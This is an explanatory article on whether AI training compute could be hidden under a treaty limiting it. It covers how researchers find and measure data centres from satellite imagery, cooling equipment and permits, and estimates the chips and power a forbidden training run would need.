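# Why AI data centres are visible today, and whether training compute could be hidden under a treaty that limits it

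## What would have to be hidden

An AI data centre is a building, or several buildings close together, filled with chips made for AI calculations. Companies use them to train AI models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers until it does its task well, and then to run the finished models for customers. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of the largest ones. It covers 99 sites that can together draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

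Some researchers want governments to agree on a limit to the computing used to train any single model. A government that keeps to such a limit while a rival secretly breaks it could end up worse off than with no limit, so most of these proposals depend on each side being able to check the other. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls detecting undeclared or "dark" facilities a critical challenge for them. Much of the hope that checking could work rests on the size of today's large data centres. But their operators currently have little reason to hide them, and a developer could break the strictest proposed limit with a very small fraction of the hardware now visible.

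### Why training needs chips, buildings and cooling

Training mostly repeats the same steps on successive batches of data. The model makes predictions about a batch, then software measures the error and adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. One such operation on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or three million billion billion.

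A treaty would limit training compute because a developer can estimate it in advance, though it is an imperfect stand-in for what a model can do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say that they would prefer a limit on capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it exists.

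An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of these operations at once. Examples include Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend. An H100 has a rated 16-bit speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Running continuously at that speed, a single H100 would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so developers split the work among thousands of chips.

They also put those chips in one place. In the usual way of training, the chips have to combine their results after every step before any of them can go on, so they sit idle while they wait for data. Short, very fast cables reduce the waiting. A training run's utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that it achieves, and half is a good result. Epoch AI notes that more capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models, and by its count the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since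 August 2024. In low-communication training, groups of chips can sit far apart because they work separately for many steps and exchange updates only rarely.

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. The largest site in Epoch AI's database, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing equipment that can draw 1,246 megawatts, enough to give off about as much heat as 800,000 household heaters running at 1.5 kilowatts each. That heat has to be removed continuously, or the machines fail. Cooling takes electricity too, so a site's facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads, is higher than its IT power, the capacity of the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts peak facility power at 1.2 times IT power for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 times for everyone else, unless evidence points to another ratio. Most of the cooling equipment is outdoors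 or on the roof, near rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, so outsiders can find and measure these sites from satellite images.

### Counting in H100s

Chips differ greatly in speed, so the common unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the computing speed of one H100 chip. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

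Epoch AI defines the H100-equivalent by the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while Scher and colleagues use its 16-bit speed. Storing numbers in 8 bits is less precise than in 16, but it lets an H100 run about twice as fast, at 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second instead of 0.99 × 10^15. The choice of definition makes little difference to the count for most recent chips, because they also run about twice as fast in 8-bit. It matters for chips with no 8-bit mode, which are mostly older. For these, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* uses the 16-bit speed. If that speed is then divided by the H100's 8-bit speed, a chip exactly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic counts as half an H100-equivalent in Epoch AI's figures and as a whole one under the draft agreement.

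The format also changes how long a training run takes. Scher and colleagues work out what 16 H100s could do in 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation:

16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that rate the chips reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. In 16-bit arithmetic both times double. The draft counts the operations done or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot halve the official size of a run by switching to shorter numbers.

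### The limits on the table

A treaty limiting compute would bar anyone under the member states' jurisdiction from training a model with more than a set amount of compute, and would include some way to check compliance. No such treaty is in force, and none looks close. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The reported terms include no limit on training. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement covers the use of AI and doesn't restrict training. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is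 the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation unlikely any time soon, since both governments see AI as an area of economic and military competition.

In July 2026, however, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP itself recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can tell who is complying, which is a reason to work on verification before anyone wants a treaty.

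The most detailed draft treaty available for testing whether training could be hidden is by Scher and colleagues, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. MIRI is a non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI, built with anything like present methods, would probably kill everyone, and the draft reflects that view. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and monitors nearly all AI chips. The draft's numbers are best guesses, which Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to revise. The table compares them with two laws already in force, neither of which bans any training.

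| Limit | Where it comes from | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft | The developer must report the run in advance, get approval and accept monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI draft | Ban on further training of models that already exist when the agreement starts |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft | Ban on training |
| 16 H100-equivalents (16-bit) in one cluster | MIRI draft | The cluster must be in a declared facility and on a register, open to inspection |
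| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | The developer has duties to publish safety information and report serious incidents |

The MIRI ban's threshold is a hundred times lower than California's. It is also below the compute used to train some models that people can already download. Besides DeepSeek-V3, Scher and colleagues name OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and they estimate that 50 to 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. They deliberately chose a low threshold because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year as methods improve. A threshold that looks strict when the treaty is signed will therefore look less strict later, and a cheat will need less hardware to reach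 the same result. The draft treaty also restricts research to try to slow this fall in the compute needed.

The hardware limit is low. The draft defines a cluster as any set of chips that share a location, have fast links between them or work together on a task. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would exceed the limit, and so would one Nvidia GB200 NVL72 system, which fills one cabinet. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that much hardware, but many companies and universities do.

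### A building, the chips, or the use

A government that meant to break such a limit could build a data centre and never report it to the monitoring body, which would make it an undeclared site. It could keep chips off the register and perhaps house them in places that look nothing like a data centre. Or it could declare every site and chip, let the inspectors in, and lie about what the machines were doing.

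*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way. It treats the unreported use of known data centres as one task for a verifier, and hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips as another. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 possible verification methods, also separates the search for covert projects from checks on declared chips. The separation makes sense because the two tasks need largely different tools. Satellites and chip counts do not help detect a lie about use, because the building and the chips are already in plain view. For that task, Baker and colleagues suggest security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between them, and power sensors. The question of whether a country could train AI on hidden hardware concerns only the building and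 the chips.

Whoever runs a hidden data centre has to deceive both the people who look for sites and the people who count chips. Those looking for sites have national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own ways of watching another from outside, such as satellites and intercepted signals. They may also have challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that another party suspects. Those counting chips do chip accounting, which means checking that the chips that factories made match the chips that have been located, scrapped or destroyed. If the count comes out short, they may still have no clue where the missing chips are, and a satellite can pick out an odd building without showing what is inside.

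Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in verification, provided that a good deal of research succeeds, but they are writing about the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Harack and colleagues think that verifying rules on AI development in data centres could be possible within a few years of serious effort. Neither of these more hopeful conclusions necessarily applies to a cluster of a few dozen chips, which the MIRI draft would also require states to find.

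### Three premises

People doubt that compute could be hidden partly because large sites are visible now. Scher and colleagues judge that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find one with around 10,000. They consider it unclear whether a site with 1,000 could be found, and say that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. These are informed guesses that no experiment has tested. Public lists are also far from complete. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30 to 79 per cent, although a site missing from a public list is not necessarily being hidden.

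The second premise is that older chips still train models, since an H100 does not slow down when its successor goes on sale. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, and this seems right for any limit set as a fixed number of FLOP. On that view, a treaty could not watch only new production and ignore the old stock, even if new chips will soon make up most of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the chips delivered worldwide at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, a count that is already old. One per cent of that is 150,000, which is more than the largest data centre in Epoch AI's records held at the end of 2024. Colossus 2, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents (8-bit), would pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about eleven minutes if a single run could use the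 whole site at half its rated speed.

The third premise concerns motive. Evidence about today's data centres comes from owners who file for permits, announce their plans to investors and build wherever power is available. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but that this may change as governments come to see what is at stake. A treaty would give some governments a reason to hide facilities, and all of them a reason to suspect one another. They expect China and the US each to assume that the other is hiding chips, whether or not it is. A verifier therefore needs to know how large a training run could stay hidden from people looking for it if its operators had planned from the start to conceal it.

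## Finding and measuring data centres that nobody is hiding

The best public evidence on how well outsiders can find and measure a data centre comes from sites whose owners don't hide them. For each site, Epoch AI's researchers first learn that it exists, then find it on a satellite image, date its construction, estimate its electrical power from the cooling equipment, and convert the power into a number of chips. A treaty verifier would want to do the same. But several of these steps use information that the owner or a local authority chose to publish, and a cheating state could stop publishing it. So at each step it matters how much the researchers learned from the image and how much from published information.

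### Learning that a site exists

Epoch AI usually learns of new sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts. The New York Times, for example, first alerted it to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. After reading that some of them were in Madison County, the researchers looked through satellite images of the area and saw a large patch of freshly cleared land. They compared the buildings there with an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana and found that they matched. Looking for one site can also reveal others. While searching an Ohio business park for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre, the researchers found new Amazon and Microsoft sites. If the images don't help, they use AI tools to look for documents such as permits, which often give a more precise address.

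In the Mississippi case, press reports had narrowed the search to a county before anyone looked at an image. Searching a whole country without a tip is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch, since even very large ones may look too generic to pick out. It was written by a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database.

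Cost is another obstacle. Commercial images cost from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Inner Mongolia covers about 1.2 million square kilometres, so photographing all of it once would cost some $18 million at the lowest price. A large government could easily pay that, and probably has its own satellites, but most research groups could not afford it. Software that spots data centres automatically would save analysts' time, though the Federation of American Scientists describes it as mostly conceptual so far.

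### Telling a data centre from a warehouse

From above, data halls and many warehouses look alike, as large buildings with flat, pale roofs. To identify a data centre, Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top. The generators, usually diesel, stand in a neat row beside the building and have no visible fans, though they may have exhaust stacks. In the United States, the substation, where high-voltage grid power comes in, is usually an open grey slab with boxes and cables on it. In China, operators often put it inside a plain rectangular building, so only the cables show. The Federation of American Scientists notes that it may also be indoors in hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates. A big building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

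How much of this an analyst can see depends on the image resolution. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels ten metres across, enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Recognising the equipment takes pixels of about 50 centimetres, and counting the fans on a cooling unit takes 30 centimetres or less, which usually means buying images. Clouds can temporarily block the view. A substation next to a data hall may belong to a neighbour, so a single feature is weak evidence on its own.

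### Dating the construction

Large sites open in stages, and a series of images can show each stage. Images taken before the roof goes on may reveal how many rows of racks (the cabinets that hold the servers) the builders have planned. It is harder to tell when a finished building starts operating.

Stargate Abilene in Texas is a campus of eight buildings where Oracle runs chips for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses images to trace its construction from the first land clearing at the end of May 2024. By 26 September 2025, Building 1 had all its equipment and many neatly parked cars outside, while trucks and construction machinery still surrounded Building 2. Four days later the developer, Crusoe, announced that the first phase was live. The researchers took Building 2's completion date, 24 December, from a regulatory filing and checked that it fitted the images.

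Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from the outside on 24 March 2026, but they had fewer cars. A month later Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operating in Abilene, about two buildings' worth. Epoch AI therefore dated the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May, two months after they looked finished. Without Oracle's post and the filing, its dates would have been noticeably less precise.

Owners' statements can also be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its developer, Khazna. In October 2024 Khazna said that it had broken ground, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, and MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* repeated the claim.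 But an image from 3 April, 18 days before the press release, shows that the builders hadn't finished laying the foundations. What looks like the steelwork was only nearing completion in August, though the analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna also first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

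Khazna was exaggerating its progress, whereas someone cheating on a treaty would want to do the opposite. The same comparison would still work on a declared site whose owner understated its size, as long as the extra capacity needed extra buildings or outdoor equipment.

Forecasts are less reliable than dates. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that plans can change even after construction begins, and gives the example of OpenAI pulling out of a planned expansion at Abilene. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, workers levelled ground for one design and then levelled it again for a new one with nine buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

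### From fans to megawatts

The cooling at a site limits how much computing equipment can run there. Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. A researcher enters the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor area it takes up, and the model estimates how much heat one unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

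Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. The ratio of facility power to IT power, 1.2 or 1.4, is called peak power usage effectiveness (PUE).

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, which get rid of heat by evaporating water. Each tower has two fans 5.5 metres across. From this the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit document states the capacity in different units, as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", and one ton to 4,396 watts:

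144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1 per cent, which is impressive for a method that starts with counting fans. But both measure how much heat the towers can remove, so their agreement doesn't confirm the next step, from cooling to IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the IT power of each building at the site at only 79 megawatts. Cooling overhead can't explain the gap between that and 210.5 megawatts. By Epoch AI's own reasoning, cooling capacity should lie somewhere between IT power and facility power, and if facility power is 1.2 times IT power, it would be about 95 megawatts per building. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling. An outsider who took the 210.5 megawatts for IT power would have overestimated the computing equipment more than twofold.

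Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity of only two sites, and its model was almost exactly right for both. For other sites, the model's figures were between 77 and 118 per cent of values from other evidence, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that 80 per cent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts would usually have between about 70 and 140. The comparison with reference data probably makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the researchers used the same data to tune it. Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, though Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large from this cause.

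Combining several sources gives better estimates. For each building at Abilene, the researchers had six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and they settled on 147. In September 2026 Oracle told investors that six buildings had a combined 618 megawatts, or 103 each. That figure is IT power, and at a ratio of 1.4 it implies a facility power of about 144 megawatts per building. This is close to the researchers' figure, but some of their six estimates had originally come from the companies.

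Colossus 2 in Memphis offers a cleaner test. In September 2025 it had 121 air-cooled chillers, machines that cool water and blow the heat into the air, and the researchers estimated that they could support about 200 megawatts. The owner later stated in a stock-market filing that the first group of chips there used about 210 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* treats that figure as covering only the servers and estimates total IT power at 239 megawatts. By that figure, the chiller-based estimate was about a sixth too low.

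The worst error that Epoch AI describes came from confusing two kinds of cooling equipment. The researchers first took the large fans at Fairwater for evaporative cooling towers like Omaha's, and the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. The fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which evaporate no water and remove much less heat per fan. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes 172 of these fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across, which is not much wider than the fans at Omaha.

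In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* estimated around 1 gigawatt per building, but warned that this was more speculative than the group's other estimates. The current estimate for the first building is 369 megawatts of IT power, or about 440 megawatts with cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI doesn't list the cooling model among its methods for that site. The researchers could catch the first mistake because the answer was absurd. They might not notice a smaller misreading of the same kind at a site with no company statements to compare it with.

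### From megawatts to chips

Once they have the IT power, the researchers divide it by the power that each chip accounts for:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For chips not made by Nvidia, the combined factor is 1.74, so a chip rated at 1 kilowatt accounts for 1.74 kilowatts of IT power, and 100 megawatts would support about 57,000 of them. At Abilene, where the companies have named the chips, a 103-megawatt building holds about 50,000 Nvidia GB200-generation chips, equal to 127,000 H100-equivalents (8-bit).

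Usually nobody outside the company knows which chips are in a building, and no satellite image can show them. Epoch AI infers the type from the owner and from what that owner was buying about three months before the building opened. A great deal depends on this inference, as its figures for Omaha show:

| Building at Omaha | In operation | Estimated IT power | Estimated H100-equivalents (8-bit) |
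|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The power is the same in every row, but the last building should have ten times the computing capacity of the first, because Google's newer chips do far more computation per watt. A 40 per cent error in the power estimate is small by comparison. To estimate a suspicious building's capacity, a verifier would need to know which chips the state could have obtained, and would probably have to assume it used the most efficient ones.

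### Horinger, where permits are scarcer

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has built one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI lists regulatory filings among its main evidence for Omaha and Abilene but not for Horinger, so its analysis of Horinger relies more on images.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the West and South zones, cooling towers and chillers crowd the roofs. In the North zone, one building has three towers and a few small chillers, and the one beside it has no discernible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, so they need much more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the North zone probably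 holds few powerful AI chips and excluded it from their estimate. Using the cooling model, they estimated that the four remaining, apparently complete buildings have 286 megawatts of IT power.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, from the same month, puts the site's current IT power at 170 megawatts. The two figures measure different things. The 286 megawatts are what the cooling could support if all four buildings were running and full. For its working estimate, Epoch AI multiplies by the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger development area, about 76 per cent:

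286 × 0.76 ≈ 217 megawatts for four buildings (Epoch AI gives 216)

One of the four buildings, which accounts for 46 megawatts of that total, was not yet operating. The other three account for 170 megawatts. Epoch AI expects the fourth to open in December 2026, which would bring the site to 216 megawatts.

The occupancy rate is the least reliable number in this calculation because it is an average for a whole district, and satellite images cannot confirm it for Huawei's buildings. If Huawei had filled every rack in the three working buildings, they would have about 224 megawatts.

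The images were more useful for telling which buildings were running. One shows condensed water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the tower fans have coloured "ghosts", which show that they were turning. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in more than one place. The researchers also noted parked cars at one building. For the fourth, they relied on a local government announcement that the building had completed an acceptance filing around 23 September.

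Cottier and Bye conclude that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They base this on estimates of Huawei's sales and a four-month delay between sale and use. Each 910C counts as roughly three-quarters of an H100, and the total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents (8-bit). The 90 per cent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a fourfold range even though Epoch AI had studied the site with seven high-resolution images. To check plausibility, they note that the site's 910Cs would be about 11 per cent of all those sold by the end of March 2026.

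Huawei wasn't hiding the site. Land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and Huawei's documents describe the type of AI server it installs there.

### Counting turbines in Memphis

Land clearing would not have given away Colossus 1, also in Memphis, because Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, put it in a former Electrolux building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first construction work to 24 April 2024, and by 2 September the site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The Federation of American Scientists, in its own case study of the site, says that the main building might not be recognisable as a data centre on its own, but the equipment around it identifies it as one.

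That equipment also gives some idea of the site's power. In July 2024 the local utility published a satellite image marked with an existing 8-megawatt substation and a planned 150-megawatt one. Later images show a third substation, about as large as the planned one. Because the utility had given the capacity of a similar substation, the analyst could infer that the third would also supply roughly 150 megawatts, which agrees with the utility's statement that xAI had asked for a further 150. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, at about 200 to 500 megawatts. Epoch AI now puts the IT power at 340 megawatts, and Anthropic, which rents the whole site, says it is more than 300.

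The grid connection wasn't ready when the chips arrived, so xAI brought in gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit, describes what followed in *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. Residents were the first to notice the turbines. In August 2024 the law centre asked the county health department for the permits and learned that there were none. In January 2025 xAI applied to run 15 turbines. On 9 April the law centre photographed the site from an aeroplane and counted 35. The mayor of Memphis then said only 15 were running.

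The law centre flew over again on 24 April with a thermal camera to check whether the turbines were running, since a turbine looks much the same on or off in visible light. The images showed heat coming from 33 of the 35 turbines, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025). xAI later removed the turbines it had no permit for. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 on a satellite image from October 2025, by which time the county had approved 15.

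The thermal images disproved an official's statement within days, and it is hard to find a better public example of outside evidence correcting a false account of a data centre. But the site's location was already public. Residents had raised the alarm, and the law centre could legally fly a camera over it, which a foreign inspector could not do without the host country's consent. Someone also had to be nearby to take the later thermal drone footage in Floodlight's *A different set of rules*, which shows turbines that xAI set up across the state line in Mississippi.

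Satellites may eventually do similar work. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists thinks heat from buildings would probably be visible at that resolution, but leaves testing this to future research.

### Why a missing site is not a hidden one

Some large data centres have little for the cooling model to measure. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack.

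Epoch AI also warns that it can easily miss sites below 100 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists set its own lower bound at 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller data centres can be inside existing commercial or industrial buildings with none of the usual signs. With the chips used at Abilene, 100 megawatts would still support more than 120,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size, running at half its rated speed, could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than two and a half hours.

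The share of the world's AI computing capacity in Epoch AI's database has risen quickly. When the database opened in November 2025, its 13 American sites held about 15 per cent. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) puts the share at roughly 27 per cent by July 2026, across more than 60 sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 per cent across 86 sites for mid-September, and by 3 December the share had reached the current 46 per cent. The 90 per cent interval around that figure is wide partly because the world total is itself estimated from chip sales.

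Epoch AI's coverage tripled in 13 months because it studied more sites, including more outside the United States, not because owners became three times as open. It still deliberately leaves many sites out. With some exceptions, it excludes data centres that opened before 2024, and it mostly studies the largest first. So the missing 54 per cent mainly reflects work that Epoch AI hasn't done or has chosen not to do.

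Other people may know a good deal about the sites missing from the free database. Liang counts only three Chinese data centres among the 60 or so it listed in July. Two months later, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) introduced a commercial database with more than 1,000 facilities in China. That total covers data centres of all kinds, many of which would not belong in a list of large AI sites, but paying customers can still learn much that the free database doesn't include.

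Everlyn and colleagues also report that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, which they attribute to fairly ordinary causes. ByteDance, the largest tenant, is private and files no annual report with American regulators, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most primary sources are in Chinese. A treaty verifier who treated every site missing from public lists as suspicious would spend most of their time investigating normal businesses.

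High coverage wouldn't prove that nothing was hidden. Epoch AI calculates the world total from estimated chip sales, so a secret site whose chips weren't counted in those estimates would be missing from both the list and the total.

### How much the owners and the law provide

Epoch AI covers six of the sites discussed here, and for each one it relied on more than images, listing company disclosures, regulatory filings or both among its evidence. In the United States, much of the paperwork exists because backup generators burn diesel, so the operator normally needs an air quality permit. Permit applications are one of the better public sources on American AI, because they may give the number and size of the generators, the number of buildings, the owner's name and even blueprints.

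Such records vary from place to place, and Epoch AI says it is harder to predict a site's future without them. Even where the law requires a permit, an operator may not have one, as with the turbines in Memphis. Generator permits have also become a poorer guide to total power, because the largest AI data centres increasingly install much less backup capacity than they need at full load.

A government would be much better placed to hide its own data centre than xAI was. It could exempt the site from permits, keep the utility quiet and choose an operator with no investors to inform. The verifier would lose the addresses, most of the chip names and many of the figures that Epoch AI uses to catch its own mistakes. The site would still give off heat, need power and show some other signs that a state can't remove by decree, but the verifier would have to find them without being told where to look.

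## Working out how much hardware a forbidden training run needs, on new chips and old

How hard a site is to find depends partly on its size, and its size depends on the limit that the cheat wants to break. The hardware for a forbidden training run follows from four numbers:

Number of chips = training compute ÷ (speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds of training)

Suppose a government wants to train a model with 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins, and allows itself 180 days, or about 15.6 million seconds. Its H100s use 16-bit arithmetic and reach 40 per cent of their rated speed:

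10^24 ÷ (0.989 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.555 × 10^7) ≈ 160 H100s

About 20 ordinary eight-chip servers would hold the H100s. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server's other power use, so the whole set needs about 0.2 megawatts and gives off as much heat as 140 household heaters. The A100, Nvidia's previous chip, is less than a third as fast, so the same run would take 515 of them. At about 0.81 kilowatts each, they would need 0.4 megawatts.

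The other rows of the table use the same assumptions:

| Training compute | H100s | Server power | A100s | Server power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 160 | 0.2 MW | 515 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,600 | 2 MW | 5,150 | 4 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 | 21 MW | 51,500 | 42 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 160,000 | 210 MW | 515,000 | 420 MW |

All four rows matter because the compute limits in different proposals vary by up to a thousandfold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a stated amount of compute. The limit is 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft, 10^25 in another proposal and 10^27 in the remaining two.

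Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 6,000 sets of servers like the one for 10^24 FLOP. The run of 10^26 FLOP would need only a sixtieth of that power. On A100s, with cooling included, the 10^26 run would take about 59 megawatts, well below the 100 megawatts under which Epoch AI says it can easily miss a site. A six-month run of 10^27 FLOP, however, would need a data centre of a size that outsiders regularly find and measure. The visibility of today's largest sites is therefore good evidence that states could enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but it is almost no evidence that they could enforce a limit of 10^24.

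### How far the estimate could be off

Different assumptions change the number of chips needed, but not by enough to make the smallest run visible. That run needs about 220 H100s at 30 per cent utilisation and about 130 at 50 per cent. Utilisation rose slowly, by a factor of about 1.1 a year, among 22 models for which Epoch AI had figures. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the number of chips. Nvidia's B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so 71 of them would be enough, about as many as one NVL72 cabinet holds.

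The most important correction raises the estimate. Developers try out designs and data on smaller models before the final training run, and they refine the model afterwards. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that the final run may use a fifth or less of a project's total compute. A government that did all this work secretly in the same 180 days might need 800 H100s and a megawatt of power. It could need less if it copied a published recipe, or if it did its early experiments openly in runs too small for the treaty to cover.

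A developer could also use fewer chips by training for longer. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft allows in an unregistered cluster, would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Whether anyone would want to wait that long depends on how fast chips and methods are improving.

### What changes with older chips

The formula adds up operations, so the total is the same whether fast or slow chips did them. A chip with a third of the speed contributes a third as much each second. An operator using old chips therefore needs more of them, with more electricity and floor space, for the same run.

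Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list the speed and power of the main AI chips. Their figures give the following requirements for 10^24 FLOP in 180 days, again at 40 per cent utilisation:

| Chip | Released | 16-bit speed (10^12 FLOP per second) | Power per chip | Chips needed | Power of the chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 125 | 300 W | 1,290 | 0.39 MW |
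| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 W | 515 | 0.21 MW |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 700 W | 160 | 0.11 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2022 | 376 | 400 W | 430 | 0.17 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 | 700 W | 210 | 0.15 MW |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 W | 71 | 0.07 MW |

A run on V100s takes over five times as much power as one on B200s, which gives a company competing on price a good reason to get rid of its V100s. A secret site using V100s would need a little under a megawatt, including power for the rest of the servers, instead of perhaps 0.15 megawatts with B200s.

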